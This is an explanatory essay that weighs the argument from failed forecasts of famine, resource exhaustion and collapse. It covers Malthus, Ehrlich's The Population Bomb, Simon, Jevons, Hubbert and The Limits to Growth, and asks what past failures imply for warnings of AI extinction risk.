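# Failed Forecasts of Famine, Exhaustion and Collapse as Evidence Against Warnings of Catastrophe

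## The argument from failed forecasts and the ideas it uses

The argument from failed forecasts is a common reply to warnings of catastrophe. Its proponents say that people have predicted famine, resource exhaustion and collapse for more than two centuries, and that the disasters did not come, so the newest warning deserves little belief. Optimists have used it against fears about public debt, population and natural resources. Some now use it against the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life.

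Most accounts of failed forecasts begin with Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that more food makes a nation better off only for a while, because its population then grows until each person has as little as before. A Malthusian forecast is a prediction that population or consumption will outrun food or resources and bring famine or collapse. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* traces such forecasts from Malthus through two bestsellers of 1948 to Ehrlich, the most famous Malthusian of the twentieth century.

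Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) was a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies and, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), helped to establish the study of how species evolve in response to one another. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". His death in March 2026 revived an old dispute. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) called him a "reverse Cassandra", meaning that his prophecies were false but widely believed. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ran a tribute in November, and *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) complained that the tribute gave his most influential book a single paragraph.

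Julian Simon (1932–1998), an economist at the University of Maryland, was Ehrlich's best-known opponent and won a bet against him on the price of metals. According to Econlib's biography of Simon, he treated natural resources as practically infinite and people as the one truly scarce resource. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, later gave the optimists a more general theory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that with the right knowledge people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve, and that nobody can foresee knowledge that does not exist yet.

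### One argument, three inferences

The reasoning is much older than Ehrlich. In 1830 the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought England was rushing toward destruction. In the review, *Southey* (reprinted by the online library Econlib), Macaulay asked why people who "see nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only deterioration ahead. He cited earlier alarms about taxes and public debt. The patriots of 1640 thought a million pounds a year in taxes would beggar the country, and statesmen in 1783 despaired over a debt of 240 million, but England still grew richer.

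Macaulay also argued that wealth grew because the industry of individuals created it faster than governments could squander it. He questioned Southey's reliability too. Southey had declared certain laws against religious dissenters immortal just before they were abolished, and Macaulay suspected that he admired the early sixteenth century because a bookish man would have been comfortable in it.

The argument from failed forecasts can rest on three different inferences. The base-rate inference is that a new warning is probably wrong because such warnings nearly always are. The inference from mechanism is that the old warnings failed because people solve problems, and that people will do so again. The inference about sources is that the warnings are poor evidence because the people who make them are biased or gain by predicting doom. Any one of the three could hold while the other two fail,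 and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, combined all three to argue against the fear of AI. He presented that fear as one more panic in a long line, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His list includes the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine, the claim of the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people (it now holds 8 billion), peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse. He applied the mechanism mostly to jobs, arguing that automation has always created more work than it destroyed. He gave the most attention to the sources. He thought people predict doom because nuclear war left a template in popular culture, because democracies have lost faith in their ability to manage themselves, and because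 frightening stories attract an audience.

Lewis did not try to show that the warnings about AI are mistaken. He wrote that the question is not whether the people who issue them are right, "since they are not", and then asked why they say such things. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the list of failed forecasts.

### What a count of past warnings needs

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the chances of an outcome in a new case. An insurer who prices a policy for a nineteen-year-old looks at other drivers of that age. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If 8 in every 100 of those drivers crashed within a year, the base rate for crashes is 8 percent. The insurer could instead have looked at owners of the same car or drivers in the same town, and each choice would have given a different figure.

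Lewis's class of warnings is very loose. It includes zombies, which people could dismiss without a record of failed prophecies, so counting them makes the failures look more numerous without making them more informative. If the class held only warnings about technologies that might kill most of humanity, nuclear weapons would be a leading case, and Lewis accepts that nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat".

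The cases also need sorting, and the bare fact that no disaster came does not sort them. Take a mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are about to fail. If the brakes were sound, this was a false alarm, a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. If they were worn and she drove on until they gave out, it was a missed warning: correct, and not acted on in time. If they were worn and she replaced them, there was an averted harm, a real danger that did not come about because someone acted on the warning. Her drive home is equally uneventful after a false alarm and after an averted harm. To tell which it was, somebody has to look at the old brake pads. (She might also have driven on worn brakes and simply never had to stop hard. Luck of that kind leaves no trace at all.)

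This matters for two of Lewis's own cases. He says that dismantling arsenals reduced the nuclear risk. If so, the absence of a nuclear war is at least partly an averted harm, and it isn't evidence that the fear was foolish. In the second case, a pundit warned in 2019 of a coming pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failed prophecy because, he says, Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. That figure is close to the count of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit probably overstated the toll, but he was right that a deadly pandemic could come, and one came within a year or so.

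A list of failed forecasts is subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases examined are not a fair sample. Old houses, for example, seem better built than new ones partly because the bad old houses have fallen down. Similarly, someone who collects failed forecasts will leave out the warnings that came true, which are recorded in histories of the wars or famines they predicted. An observer selection effect is the special case in which people can observe only outcomes that leave observers alive. For example, everyone who can report on thirty years of cycling without a helmet has survived it.

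The base-rate inference succeeds only if someone fixes the class of warnings before looking at the outcomes, searches as hard for warnings that came true as for failures, and separates false alarms from averted harms. The new warning must also be a typical member of the class. Macaulay recognized this last condition. He granted that he could not prove the pessimists of 1830 wrong, but added that all their predecessors had spoken "with just as much apparent reason". His argument depends mostly on that clause, because if a new warning rests on better reasons than the old ones did, the old failures count for much less against it.

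Even a reliable count of past warnings supports only a low probability that the next one will come true. If one warning in fifty had come true, the natural starting estimate for the next would be 2 percent. A risk of that size is alarming when the possible harm is human extinction, even though it would be negligible for a minor harm.

### What an appeal to problem-solving needs

Simon saw nothing in physics or economics to stop people from using their resourcefulness to solve one shortage after another, with solutions that "after an adjustment period" would leave them better off than before. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes this argument from his book *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). On this view, a larger population causes more problems in the short run but also has more people to solve them.

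Reason's *Does Doom Loom?* (1984) distinguishes this from the record alone. It argues that experience is a powerful guide to the future, but only "absent strong theoretical reasons to the contrary", and that many long trends reverse, as the number of horses in the United States did. A trend lasts as long as its cause, so an optimist makes a better case by identifying the cause than by extrapolating the trend.

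The appeal to mechanism has two advantages over counting failed forecasts. It does not depend on who compiled the list, and it gives an optimist some idea of where optimism should stop. But the explanation of the past has to be correct. If a famine forecast failed because its author had the wrong figures from the start, or because harvests happened to be good, the failure is little evidence of human ingenuity. The same cause also has to operate in the new case. A shortage of copper raises its price, so everyone notices early and anyone who finds a substitute can grow rich. A failed attempt does little harm, and others can try again. These conditions do not automatically hold for an engineered disease or a war.

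As Simon words it, his claim has two limits. He says that nothing prevents people from solving a problem, which is weaker than saying that they will solve it. He also refers to an "adjustment period," which is possible only if people survive to adjust.

The optimists' slogan also leaves out the role of warnings. *Does Doom Loom?* describes people responding to "newly arisen or soon-expected problems", and someone has to foresee a problem before others can expect it. Warnings are therefore sometimes part of how people solve problems. Anyone who relies on human problem-solving has a reason to hear new warnings out, since a society that had learned to ignore them would solve fewer problems in time.

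### What a charge of bias needs

Simon made the inference about sources for much of his career. In *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980), an article in *Science*, he complained that journals and newspapers widely publish "false bad news" despite contrary evidence. In his last book, *Hoodwinking the Nation*, he asked why the media report such news and why the public believes it. A review published by FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, summarizes the commercial part of the answer as "Bad news sells".

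The climatologist Stephen Schneider once told an interviewer that scientists who want public support "have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little of their doubts, which seemed to confirm such critics' suspicions. The American Physical Society later printed the fuller passage, along with his complaint that Simon and others had quoted him only in part. In it, Schneider describes an ethical bind between being effective and being honest, and hopes that scientists will be both. The remark does show that at least one prominent scientist felt tempted to exaggerate, though some of the critics who used it quoted it selectively.

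Some people also pay for reassurance. The economist Jesse Shapiro describes how, in the decade after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report in 1990, conservative think tanks and other organisations worked to persuade the public that the evidence for warming was highly uncertain, partly by putting like-minded scientists in touch with journalists. Anyone who judges claims by the motives behind them has to consider the motives on both sides.

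Suppose, though, that the charge of bias is wholly true. How far should it lower belief in the danger? Probability theory gives a definite answer through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

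A careful source might warn in 90 of 100 cases of real danger and in 30 of 100 harmless ones. The ratio of these rates is 3, so its warning should triple the odds of danger. A habitual pessimist might warn in 90 of 100 cases of either kind. The ratio is then 1, and the warning should not change the odds. If a critic shows that a source is biased in this way, its warning no longer counts as evidence, but the danger remains as likely as it seemed before the warning. To lower the odds below that level, the critic would have to show that the source warns more often when there is no danger, and neither Simon nor Lewis claimed this.

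A critic who accuses the source of a warning of carelessness or self-interest also has to answer the source's reasons, because a reader can check an argument without knowing why its author made it. The accusation can also weaken the base-rate inference. If careless or self-interested people issued most of the failed warnings, those failures are a poor guide to whether a careful warning will fail, though they remain a good guide to careless ones.

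### The size of the harm and the confidence of the forecast

Warnings of catastrophe differ greatly in severity. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have killed hundreds of millions of people but left most of humanity alive. A forecast of collapse goes further and predicts that a whole society or economy will break down, as in the claim, which Down To Earth attributes to the Ehrlichs, that England "will not exist in the year 2000". The most severe warnings are of extinction, which writers on the subject group with any permanent loss of humanity's prospects under the term "existential risk".

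The size of a predicted catastrophe affects whether the historical record could include a warning that came true. Famines, wars and plagues have killed millions many times, so many warnings of mass death have come true. Societies have collapsed more rarely, though Macaulay himself made an exception for the calamities that ruined the Roman empire. Human extinction has never happened, and no historian would have survived to record it. Every extinction warning on record has therefore either failed or not yet been resolved, and this would be so whether the dangers had been imaginary or grave.

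The other difference is confidence. "This will happen" and "this has a 5 percent chance of happening" are both warnings, and both may appear on a list of things that did not happen. But the event's failure to happen refutes the first and is only weak evidence against the second. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave odds in a 1963 *Playboy* interview, which *Don't Pause AI Research* reprints in part. He said that the human race might well be extinct by the end of the century and that the odds were "about three to one against survival". In 1960 scientists gave an exact date for the end of the world, 13 November 2026, according to DeGeurin's (2026) *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. On AI, the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Norman Lewis's (2023) *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, says only that mitigating the risk of extinction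 "should be a global priority". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has been far more definite. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* quotes him as seeing no "hopeful outcomes at this point" on his model.

| Warning | Harm foretold | Confidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists writing in 1960 | End of the world | Stated as fact | 13 November 2026 |
| Russell, 1963 | Extinction | About 75 percent | End of the century |
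| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Stated as fact | The 1970s |
| Yudkowsky on AI | Extinction | Close to certain | None in the quoted remark |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | No figure | None |

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is false if the date passes without it. A warning that it has a 5 percent chance of happening could still have been right, because events with that chance fail to happen 95 times in 100. But if twenty independent warnings each deserved 5 percent, the chance that none would come true is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, and for a hundred such warnings it is under 1 percent. A hundred such warnings with none coming true would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasters had set their figures too high, provided that the harms were not so large that nobody would have survived to count them.

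Ehrlich's forecast is far from the 2023 statement on both scales, so its failure is weaker evidence against the statement than against Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But caution also makes a warning harder to test. Demsas, a critic of Ehrlich, credits him with being "remarkably specific", which allowed everyone to see that he was wrong. The passage of time can't show the same of a warning of extinction that gives neither a number nor a date.

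## Forecasts of mass famine and what happened

### Malthus's two series

Malthus's argument compares two rates of growth. A population that nothing holds back grows by a constant ratio, and he took the young United States, where land was plentiful, as evidence that it can double every twenty-five years. The food supply, he thought, could at best grow by a constant amount, so that every twenty-five years farmers would add as much as the whole country had produced at the start. In steps of twenty-five years the two series are:

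population: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512

food: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

After 225 years the population would be 512 times its original size, and the food supply only ten times its original size. Malthus argued that something must already be holding population down everywhere, and he wanted to know what it was. He did not expect the calculated gap to occur. Some checks raise the death rate, such as hunger, disease and war, and others lower the birth rate, such as late marriage. In 1798 he classed all of them as misery or vice.

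He softened this in the much longer second edition (1803) by adding "moral restraint", which meant putting off marriage until one could support children and staying chaste in the meantime. A nation could then limit its numbers without misery or vice, although he doubted that many people would show such restraint. He kept revising the essay until 1826.

Malthus therefore made a conditional claim and set no date for a famine. His food series was the weak part, since he offered little support for it beyond saying that nobody could suppose a faster increase. The population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million in 1801 to more than 32 million in 1901, and people ate better at the end of the century than at the start. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) credits new crops and farming techniques with forestalling the catastrophe. Imported grain also helped, and contraception, which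 Malthus condemned, later slowed population growth.

### The dated claims of 1967 to 1971

The forecasters of the 1960s assumed the same geometric growth but attached dates to it. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) estimated that the world's population would double in about 37 years. It took 43 years, growing from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. His estimate of population growth was nearly right, but his forecast of mass famine was wrong.

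People quote two versions of Ehrlich's opening forecast, from different editions. He placed the famines in "the 1970's" in the first edition, of May 1968, and in "the 1970s and 1980s" in the revised text of 1971. In 1968 he estimated that at least three and a half million people would starve that year, a handful compared with the numbers who would starve "in a decade or so". In the revised text he expected at least ten million to starve in every year of the 1970s, and he put the far larger numbers "before the end of the century". He did not change his statement that the next nine years would probably tell the story.

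Ehrlich went further in interviews and lectures. The science writer Matt Ridley, a harsh critic, collected several examples in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). In 1970 Ehrlich expected 100 to 200 million people a year to be starving to death within the decade. He also expected deaths to cut the world's population to about 1.5 billion by 1985. Ridley quotes his remark about England in full, and it is milder than the version critics usually repeat. Ehrlich said that if he were a gambler he would take "even money" that England would not exist in 2000, a forecast of 50 percent.

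Ridley says Ehrlich forecast that cancer from pesticides would cut American life expectancy to 42 years by 1980. That figure comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", which Ehrlich published in 1969 as an imaginary history of the coming decade, so it belongs in a different category from the other items on Ridley's list.

William Paddock, a plant pathologist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, gave the most exact date in the title of their book *Famine 1975!* (1967). They borrowed triage from military medicine, in which overwhelmed doctors treat only the wounded whom treatment can save. The United States, they argued, should send food only to countries that could become self-sufficient with help. They thought that Libya could do without because it had oil money, that West Pakistan was a promising case, and that India was probably beyond saving and should get nothing more. Ehrlich, who described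 this proposal admiringly as their main one, thought there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of it.

| Claim | Made in | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine by 1975 | *Famine 1975!*, 1967 | Prediction | Regional famines only |
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Prediction | A few million famine deaths |
| The world death rate rises substantially | Same | Prediction | It fell |
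| India cannot feed itself by 1971, "if ever" | Same | Prediction | Roughly right about 1971, wrong about "ever" |
| Nuclear war or, at best, up to half a billion starved | Same | Scenario | None of it happened |
| American life expectancy of 42 by 1980 | "Eco-Catastrophe!", 1969 | Scenario | About 74 |
| 100 to 200 million starve each year | Remarks of 1970 | Prediction | Nothing close to it |
| About 1.5 billion people left by 1985 | Remarks of 1970 | Prediction | About 4.9 billion |
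| England gone by 2000 | Remarks of about 1970 | Bet at even odds | Lost |
| At least ten million starve in each year of the 1970s | Revised edition, 1971 | Prediction | Far too high for famine; disputed for all deaths linked to hunger |

### What the figures show

Famines did kill people in the 1970s, including in Ethiopia, in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and war or misgovernment had a large part in most of them. *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* (Nater 2026), written for Population Connection, an organisation that Ehrlich co-founded, puts the toll since the late 1960s at several million. Ehrlich had forecast hundreds of millions of deaths within ten years. Even a toll of ten million over more than fifty years would be a twentieth of 200 million, the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" can mean.

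Optimists often prefer a more dramatic comparison. Ridley cites figures from Our World in Data, a research website, for famines that killed more than 100,000 people each. Such famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, a fall of 99 percent after adjusting for population growth. The arithmetic is right, but most of the 1960s deaths occurred in China's famine of 1959–61. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the countryside, officials reported harvests that did not exist and the state took its share of them, leaving villagers to starve. That famine ended seven years before *The Population Bomb* appeared, and overpopulation did not cause it. Without China, the fall since the 1960s is much smaller. The comparison is good evidence that the world has become safer from famine, but it is a poor test of Ehrlich's prediction, because the 1960s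 figure is so high that almost any later decade would look much better.

A defender of Ehrlich could object that counts of famine deaths miss most of the people who die of hunger. Ehrlich himself argued that hungry people weaken and die of diseases, which are then recorded as the cause of death. His estimate of three and a half million starvation deaths in 1968 included these people, so famine counts can't establish whether ten million people a year starved in this wider sense in the 1970s.

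His forecast that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate" avoids the problem, because the death rate covers deaths from every cause. Reason gives the rate as 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 and 8 in 2023, and it was already falling during the 1970s. If starvation had killed even 100 million people a year in that decade, the rate would have more than tripled. A young population has a low death rate whatever its health, so life expectancy is the better measure. It rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

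The most quoted numbers on hunger among the living come from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that tracks food supplies. Reason writes that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 percent in 1969–71 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The first figure covers only developing countries, but the second comes from a different series that covers the whole world, including rich countries where few people go hungry. The FAO also revised its methods between the two. Its 2024 estimate of about 670 million undernourished people is roughly 10 percent of the population of developing countries, so the correction is small. The FAO's older series is more useful for judging Ehrlich because it covers the 1970s with one method. In that series, the share in developing countries fell from 37 percent in 1969–71 to about 28 percent in 1979–81, but the number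 of hungry people hardly fell because the population was growing quickly.

Food per person has also increased. Reason reports that daily calories have risen by more than a third since the 1960s, and according to Ridley the food supply has outgrown population on every continent. Many people can still go hungry when the average is high. Bangladesh had more grain per person in the year of its famine than in the years around it, but floods had cost labourers their wages just as prices soared. Ehrlich, however, forecast a shortage of food itself, and the average is a fair test of that forecast.

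### Why the famines did not come

The timing of Ehrlich's book partly explains its gloom. According to FAO figures he cites, bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 wiped out the gains in food production that developing countries had made over the previous ten years, and in 1966 the average person had 2 percent less to eat. Ehrlich saw this as the start of a trend, though he conceded in passing that the monsoons, which the Indian government blamed, had been bad. The weather improved in 1967, and he expected food per person to be 5 or 6 percent higher than in 1966 but still below the 1964 level.

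The larger cause was the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain when farmers gave them fertilizer and water. The agronomist Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its best-known variety, IR8, in 1966. India bought about 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed that year, and its wheat crop rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

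Ehrlich knew about the new seeds, although critics sometimes write as if they took him by surprise. Nater says he could not foresee the scale of their success. Ehrlich called them the current programme with the highest potential to reduce the coming famines. He reported that farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres with them in the 1967–68 season and that the seeds could at least double yields under good conditions. Rice farmers in poor countries were getting 1,000 to 1,500 pounds an acre, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 in countries such as Japan and the United States.

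He also gave reasons for doubt. Much of the land lacked irrigation, and many farmers could not get credit. He also cited William Paddock's worry that an unknown disease might sweep through wheat that nobody had tested for long. These worries were sensible, but his confidence in setting the good news aside is harder to defend. He prudently recommended planning on the pessimistic estimates, but in the prologue he presented the pessimistic outcome as certain.

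One of the forecasts he relied on soon proved wrong. At a conference on world hunger, Louis Bean had concluded from eighteen years of data that Indian grain production had reached its maximum, at 93 to 95 million tons. He gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested about 94 million tons in 1968–69, then nearly 100 million, then 108 million. Another expert, Raymond Ewell, did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India gained about 180 million and fed them without a famine, although many remained badly nourished.

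Trade and relief also mattered. In 1966 the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India, a quarter of the American crop. Ehrlich thought such help was ending because the American surpluses were gone. He counted most rich countries as overpopulated because they could not grow enough to feed themselves, and warned that they would find their money "rather indigestible" once nobody had food to sell. Exporters kept selling, and India continued to import grain in bad years of the 1970s while its own harvests grew.

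Falling fertility came too late to explain why the mass famine forecast for the 1970s did not happen. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports a worldwide drop from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008. The 1972 figure looks like one for poorer countries, since United Nations estimates for the whole world in the early 1970s are nearer 4.5, but fertility fell either way. Ehrlich attributed the fall to girls' education, jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of children. Ridley adds that parents plan smaller families once they can trust their children to survive. But the world still had some 900 million more people in 1980 than in 1968. Farmers fed this fast-growing population, and slower growth made their task easier only in later decades.

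### Whether the warnings helped

The dates rule out most of the case for thinking that Ehrlich prevented the famines by frightening governments into action. By May 1968, when his book was published, the new wheat was already growing in India and Pakistan, and the largest shipments of American grain had already gone. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951. The American government had spent $33 million on family planning in 1967 and planned to spend $56 million in 1968. Ehrlich's own account includes these facts and uses most of them to show how little was being done. Smithsonian Magazine also notes that readers at first ignored the book, which sold in the millions only later.

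Warnings made before Ehrlich's have a better claim to having helped prevent famine. In 1959 the Indian government predicted a serious gap between food and population by 1965–66, and Kovarik names older scientists, among them the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who raised the alarm before Ehrlich did. American foundations paid for research on wheat and rice in large part because they feared hunger in Asia. Borlaug shared that fear. According to Kovarik, he agreed with Ehrlich in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had provided only a temporary reprieve and that population control was also essential. If everyone in 1950 had dismissed worries about food as Malthusian nonsense, the new seeds might well have arrived later. The danger in India in 1966 was real, and people averted at least part of the harm.

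But Ehrlich cannot take credit on those grounds for the forecast that made him famous, because he predicted that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The Green Revolution was such a programme. It would not have disproved a milder forecast that famine would come unless governments acted.

### Ehrlich's defence

One of his admirers' replies is that the worst passages were scenarios. The book contains three, and Ehrlich told readers they were "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, Chinese bombs explode off the American coast and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, a general nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he offered as the cheerful one, as many as half a billion people starve. The fact that these scenarios did not come true should not count against him.

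This defence is incomplete, however. The prologue contains no such disclaimer, and in the chapter on food he wrote that the scale of the famines was hard to guess, "But there will be famines." He also wrote that the scenarios "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur". He challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario than his third, and joked that he would not accept one in which aliens arrived with food parcels. So he meant the three scenarios to cover roughly the range of plausible outcomes, and the 1970s turned out far better than the best of them.

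Another reply is that he was early. Ridley reports that the *New York Times* obituary called the forecasts "premature", and answers that they were "radically, completely, spectacularly wrong". Ehrlich himself never gave much ground. In 2008 he still expected an unhappy rise in the death rate, and in 2023 he admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones". The word "premature" would be fair if the famines had come in 1990. Almost sixty years after the book, it amounts to a new forecast with no deadline. (The crude death rate may well rise in the coming decades simply because there will be more old people. That would not vindicate him.)

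One defence concedes that the forecasts about food failed but argues that the harm will come in another form. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) concluded in *The Population Bomb Revisited* that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* mattered even more than it had forty years earlier. Kovarik reports that Ehrlich, in the same year, said the book had been "way too optimistic" given climate change and pollution. Nater, who makes the case in more detail, concedes that the predictions of mass starvation failed but argues that modern farming fed the extra people at the expense of forests, water, wildlife and the climate. By the count she cites, humanity has left the safe range for seven of the nine natural processes on which life depends.

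This argument has some merit. The book's passages on carbon dioxide and on lead from petrol have held up much better than those on food, and high-yield farming does use a great deal of fertilizer and water. But environmental damage is a different harm from famine, with a different cause and different evidence, so it does not prove the famine forecasts right. If farming is damaging the conditions it depends on, ecologists can show this with measurements of soil, water and climate. Ehrlich's forecast that Indians would starve in 1975 makes their case neither stronger nor weaker.

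### Coercive population policy

Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and kept those words in the revised edition. Many of his proposals there were financial, such as higher taxes for each child, luxury taxes on cribs and nappies, and prizes for childless couples. He discussed putting sterilants in the water supply but dropped the idea because no suitable drug existed and the public would never accept it. He proposed harsher measures for poor countries. An Indian official, S. Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the American government should have pressed India to do it and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He conceded that this was perhaps coercion, "but coercion in a good cause".

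India did something similar during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree. Her son Sanjay led a campaign in which officials withheld permits, rations and housing from people who refused sterilisation. Ridley puts the number sterilised at eight million. China restricted most couples to one child from about 1980.

Ehrlich probably made coercion more respectable, but there is little evidence that he caused any particular programme. Ridley writes that the American government took up Ehrlich's suggestion and that the World Bank refused Gandhi loans until she began sterilising people, though he cites no document for either claim. Nater leaves open how much influence Ehrlich had. The dates suggest a limited role. The idea of compulsory sterilisation came from within the Indian government before Ehrlich's book existed, and President Johnson was already releasing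 food aid to India in small instalments in 1966 to force changes in its farm policy. In China's case, historians give more weight to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European mathematical models of population in 1978. Ehrlich was a prominent voice in a movement that had many others in foundations, aid agencies and governments. He did publicly advocate what India went on to do, and Nater, who admires him, says his openness to coercion deserves criticism and that she knows of no occasion on which he publicly renounced it.

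At the end of the book, Ehrlich defended acting on his forecast with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because the believer loses nothing if there is no God. "If I'm wrong, people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier," he wrote. That may be true of clinics that offer contraception to people who want it, but it is not true of forced sterilisation, and still less of the Paddocks' triage. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice in 1968 and stopped sending grain to India, people there could have starved because of a wrong forecast.

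## Forecasts of resource exhaustion and The Limits to Growth

Coal cannot be regrown each year as crops can, and even optimists accept that the stock of fuels and metals is finite. People who forecast the exhaustion of these resources have much more trouble establishing how large the usable stock is and when its decline will begin to cause harm.

### Jevons on coal and Hubbert on oil

In the 1860s members of the House of Commons asked whether a shortage of coal might end Britain's industrial lead. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated in 1861 how much coal the country had, but nobody had studied how depletion would affect the economy. The economist William Stanley Jevons took up the question. He wrote his book on it in a single summer, hoping for national recognition, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

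In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible", although people often remember him as predicting that the country would run out of coal. He expected coal to become expensive as miners dug deeper. Britain used about 84 million tons in 1861, and its use was rising by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate it would need 2,600 million tons a year by 1961, and within 110 years it would have burned more than the 83,000 million tons in Hull's estimate. Jevons concluded that the growth had to stop and that countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States, would overtake Britain.

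He was right on both points, though coal was only one reason for Britain's relative decline. British output peaked in 1913 at about 290 million tons, when his growth rate would have required 500 million. But he underestimated the substitutes, dismissing petroleum as scarcer than coal. The blog post *the coal question* (2012) points out that the world's use of fossil fuels went on growing at roughly his 3.5 percent until the 1970s, helped by huge oilfields he knew nothing about. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, with a great deal of coal still in the ground.

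Marion King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more exact forecast at an oil industry meeting in Texas in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* he assumed that the yearly output of a finite fuel rises and falls along a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve equals all the fuel that anyone will ever extract, so Hubbert could calculate the date of the peak from past output and an estimate of that total. If the total was 150 billion barrels, American oil output would peak in about 1965. Hubbert thought this total too low and, according to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*, "arbitrarily added 50 billion barrels", which moved the peak to about 1970.

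American oil output did peak in November 1970. Production that year was 3.5 billion barrels, compared with the 3 billion Hubbert had forecast, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Admirers called him a prophet, partly because he had stood by his forecast when government geologists were more optimistic.

The forecast did less well later. Hubbert expected world output to peak in about 2000, but Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* reports that it passed 30 billion barrels in 2014, more than twice the peak he forecast. In the United States, drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and crude output passed its 1970 record in 2018. His defenders can fairly reply that he was forecasting conventional oil production in the mainland states, which did decline. Even so, his curve was a badly wrong guide to total American output in 2020, because his estimate of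 how much oil could be recovered depended on what drillers knew how to do in 1956.

### Why reserves do not give a date of exhaustion

Reserves are deposits that companies have already found and can extract at a profit with current methods and prices. Suppose a country has reserves of 100 tons of some metal and uses 5 tons a year. At that rate, the reserves would last 20 years. If use grows by 3 percent a year, they would last less than 16. But if use stays at 5 tons and companies add 6 tons to the reserves each year, then after 20 years the country will have used the original 100 tons and still have reserves of 120 tons, enough for another 24 years.

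The division was correct, but reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, which is much less than the planet holds. Exploration is expensive, and a company gains little by proving ore that it will not mine for fifty years. Reserves also grow when a higher price or a better process makes known deposits profitable to mine.

The most disputed use of this arithmetic appeared in a bestseller of 1972. The Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, businessmen and officials, had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the long-term prospects of the world economy. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, printed a table of nineteen fuels and metals with three lifetimes for each. If s is reserves divided by yearly use and r is the yearly growth in use, the lifetimes are:

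constant use: s

growing use: ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

growing use and five times the reserves: ln(5rs + 1) ÷ r

| Resource | Constant use (years) | Growing use (years) | Growing use, five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

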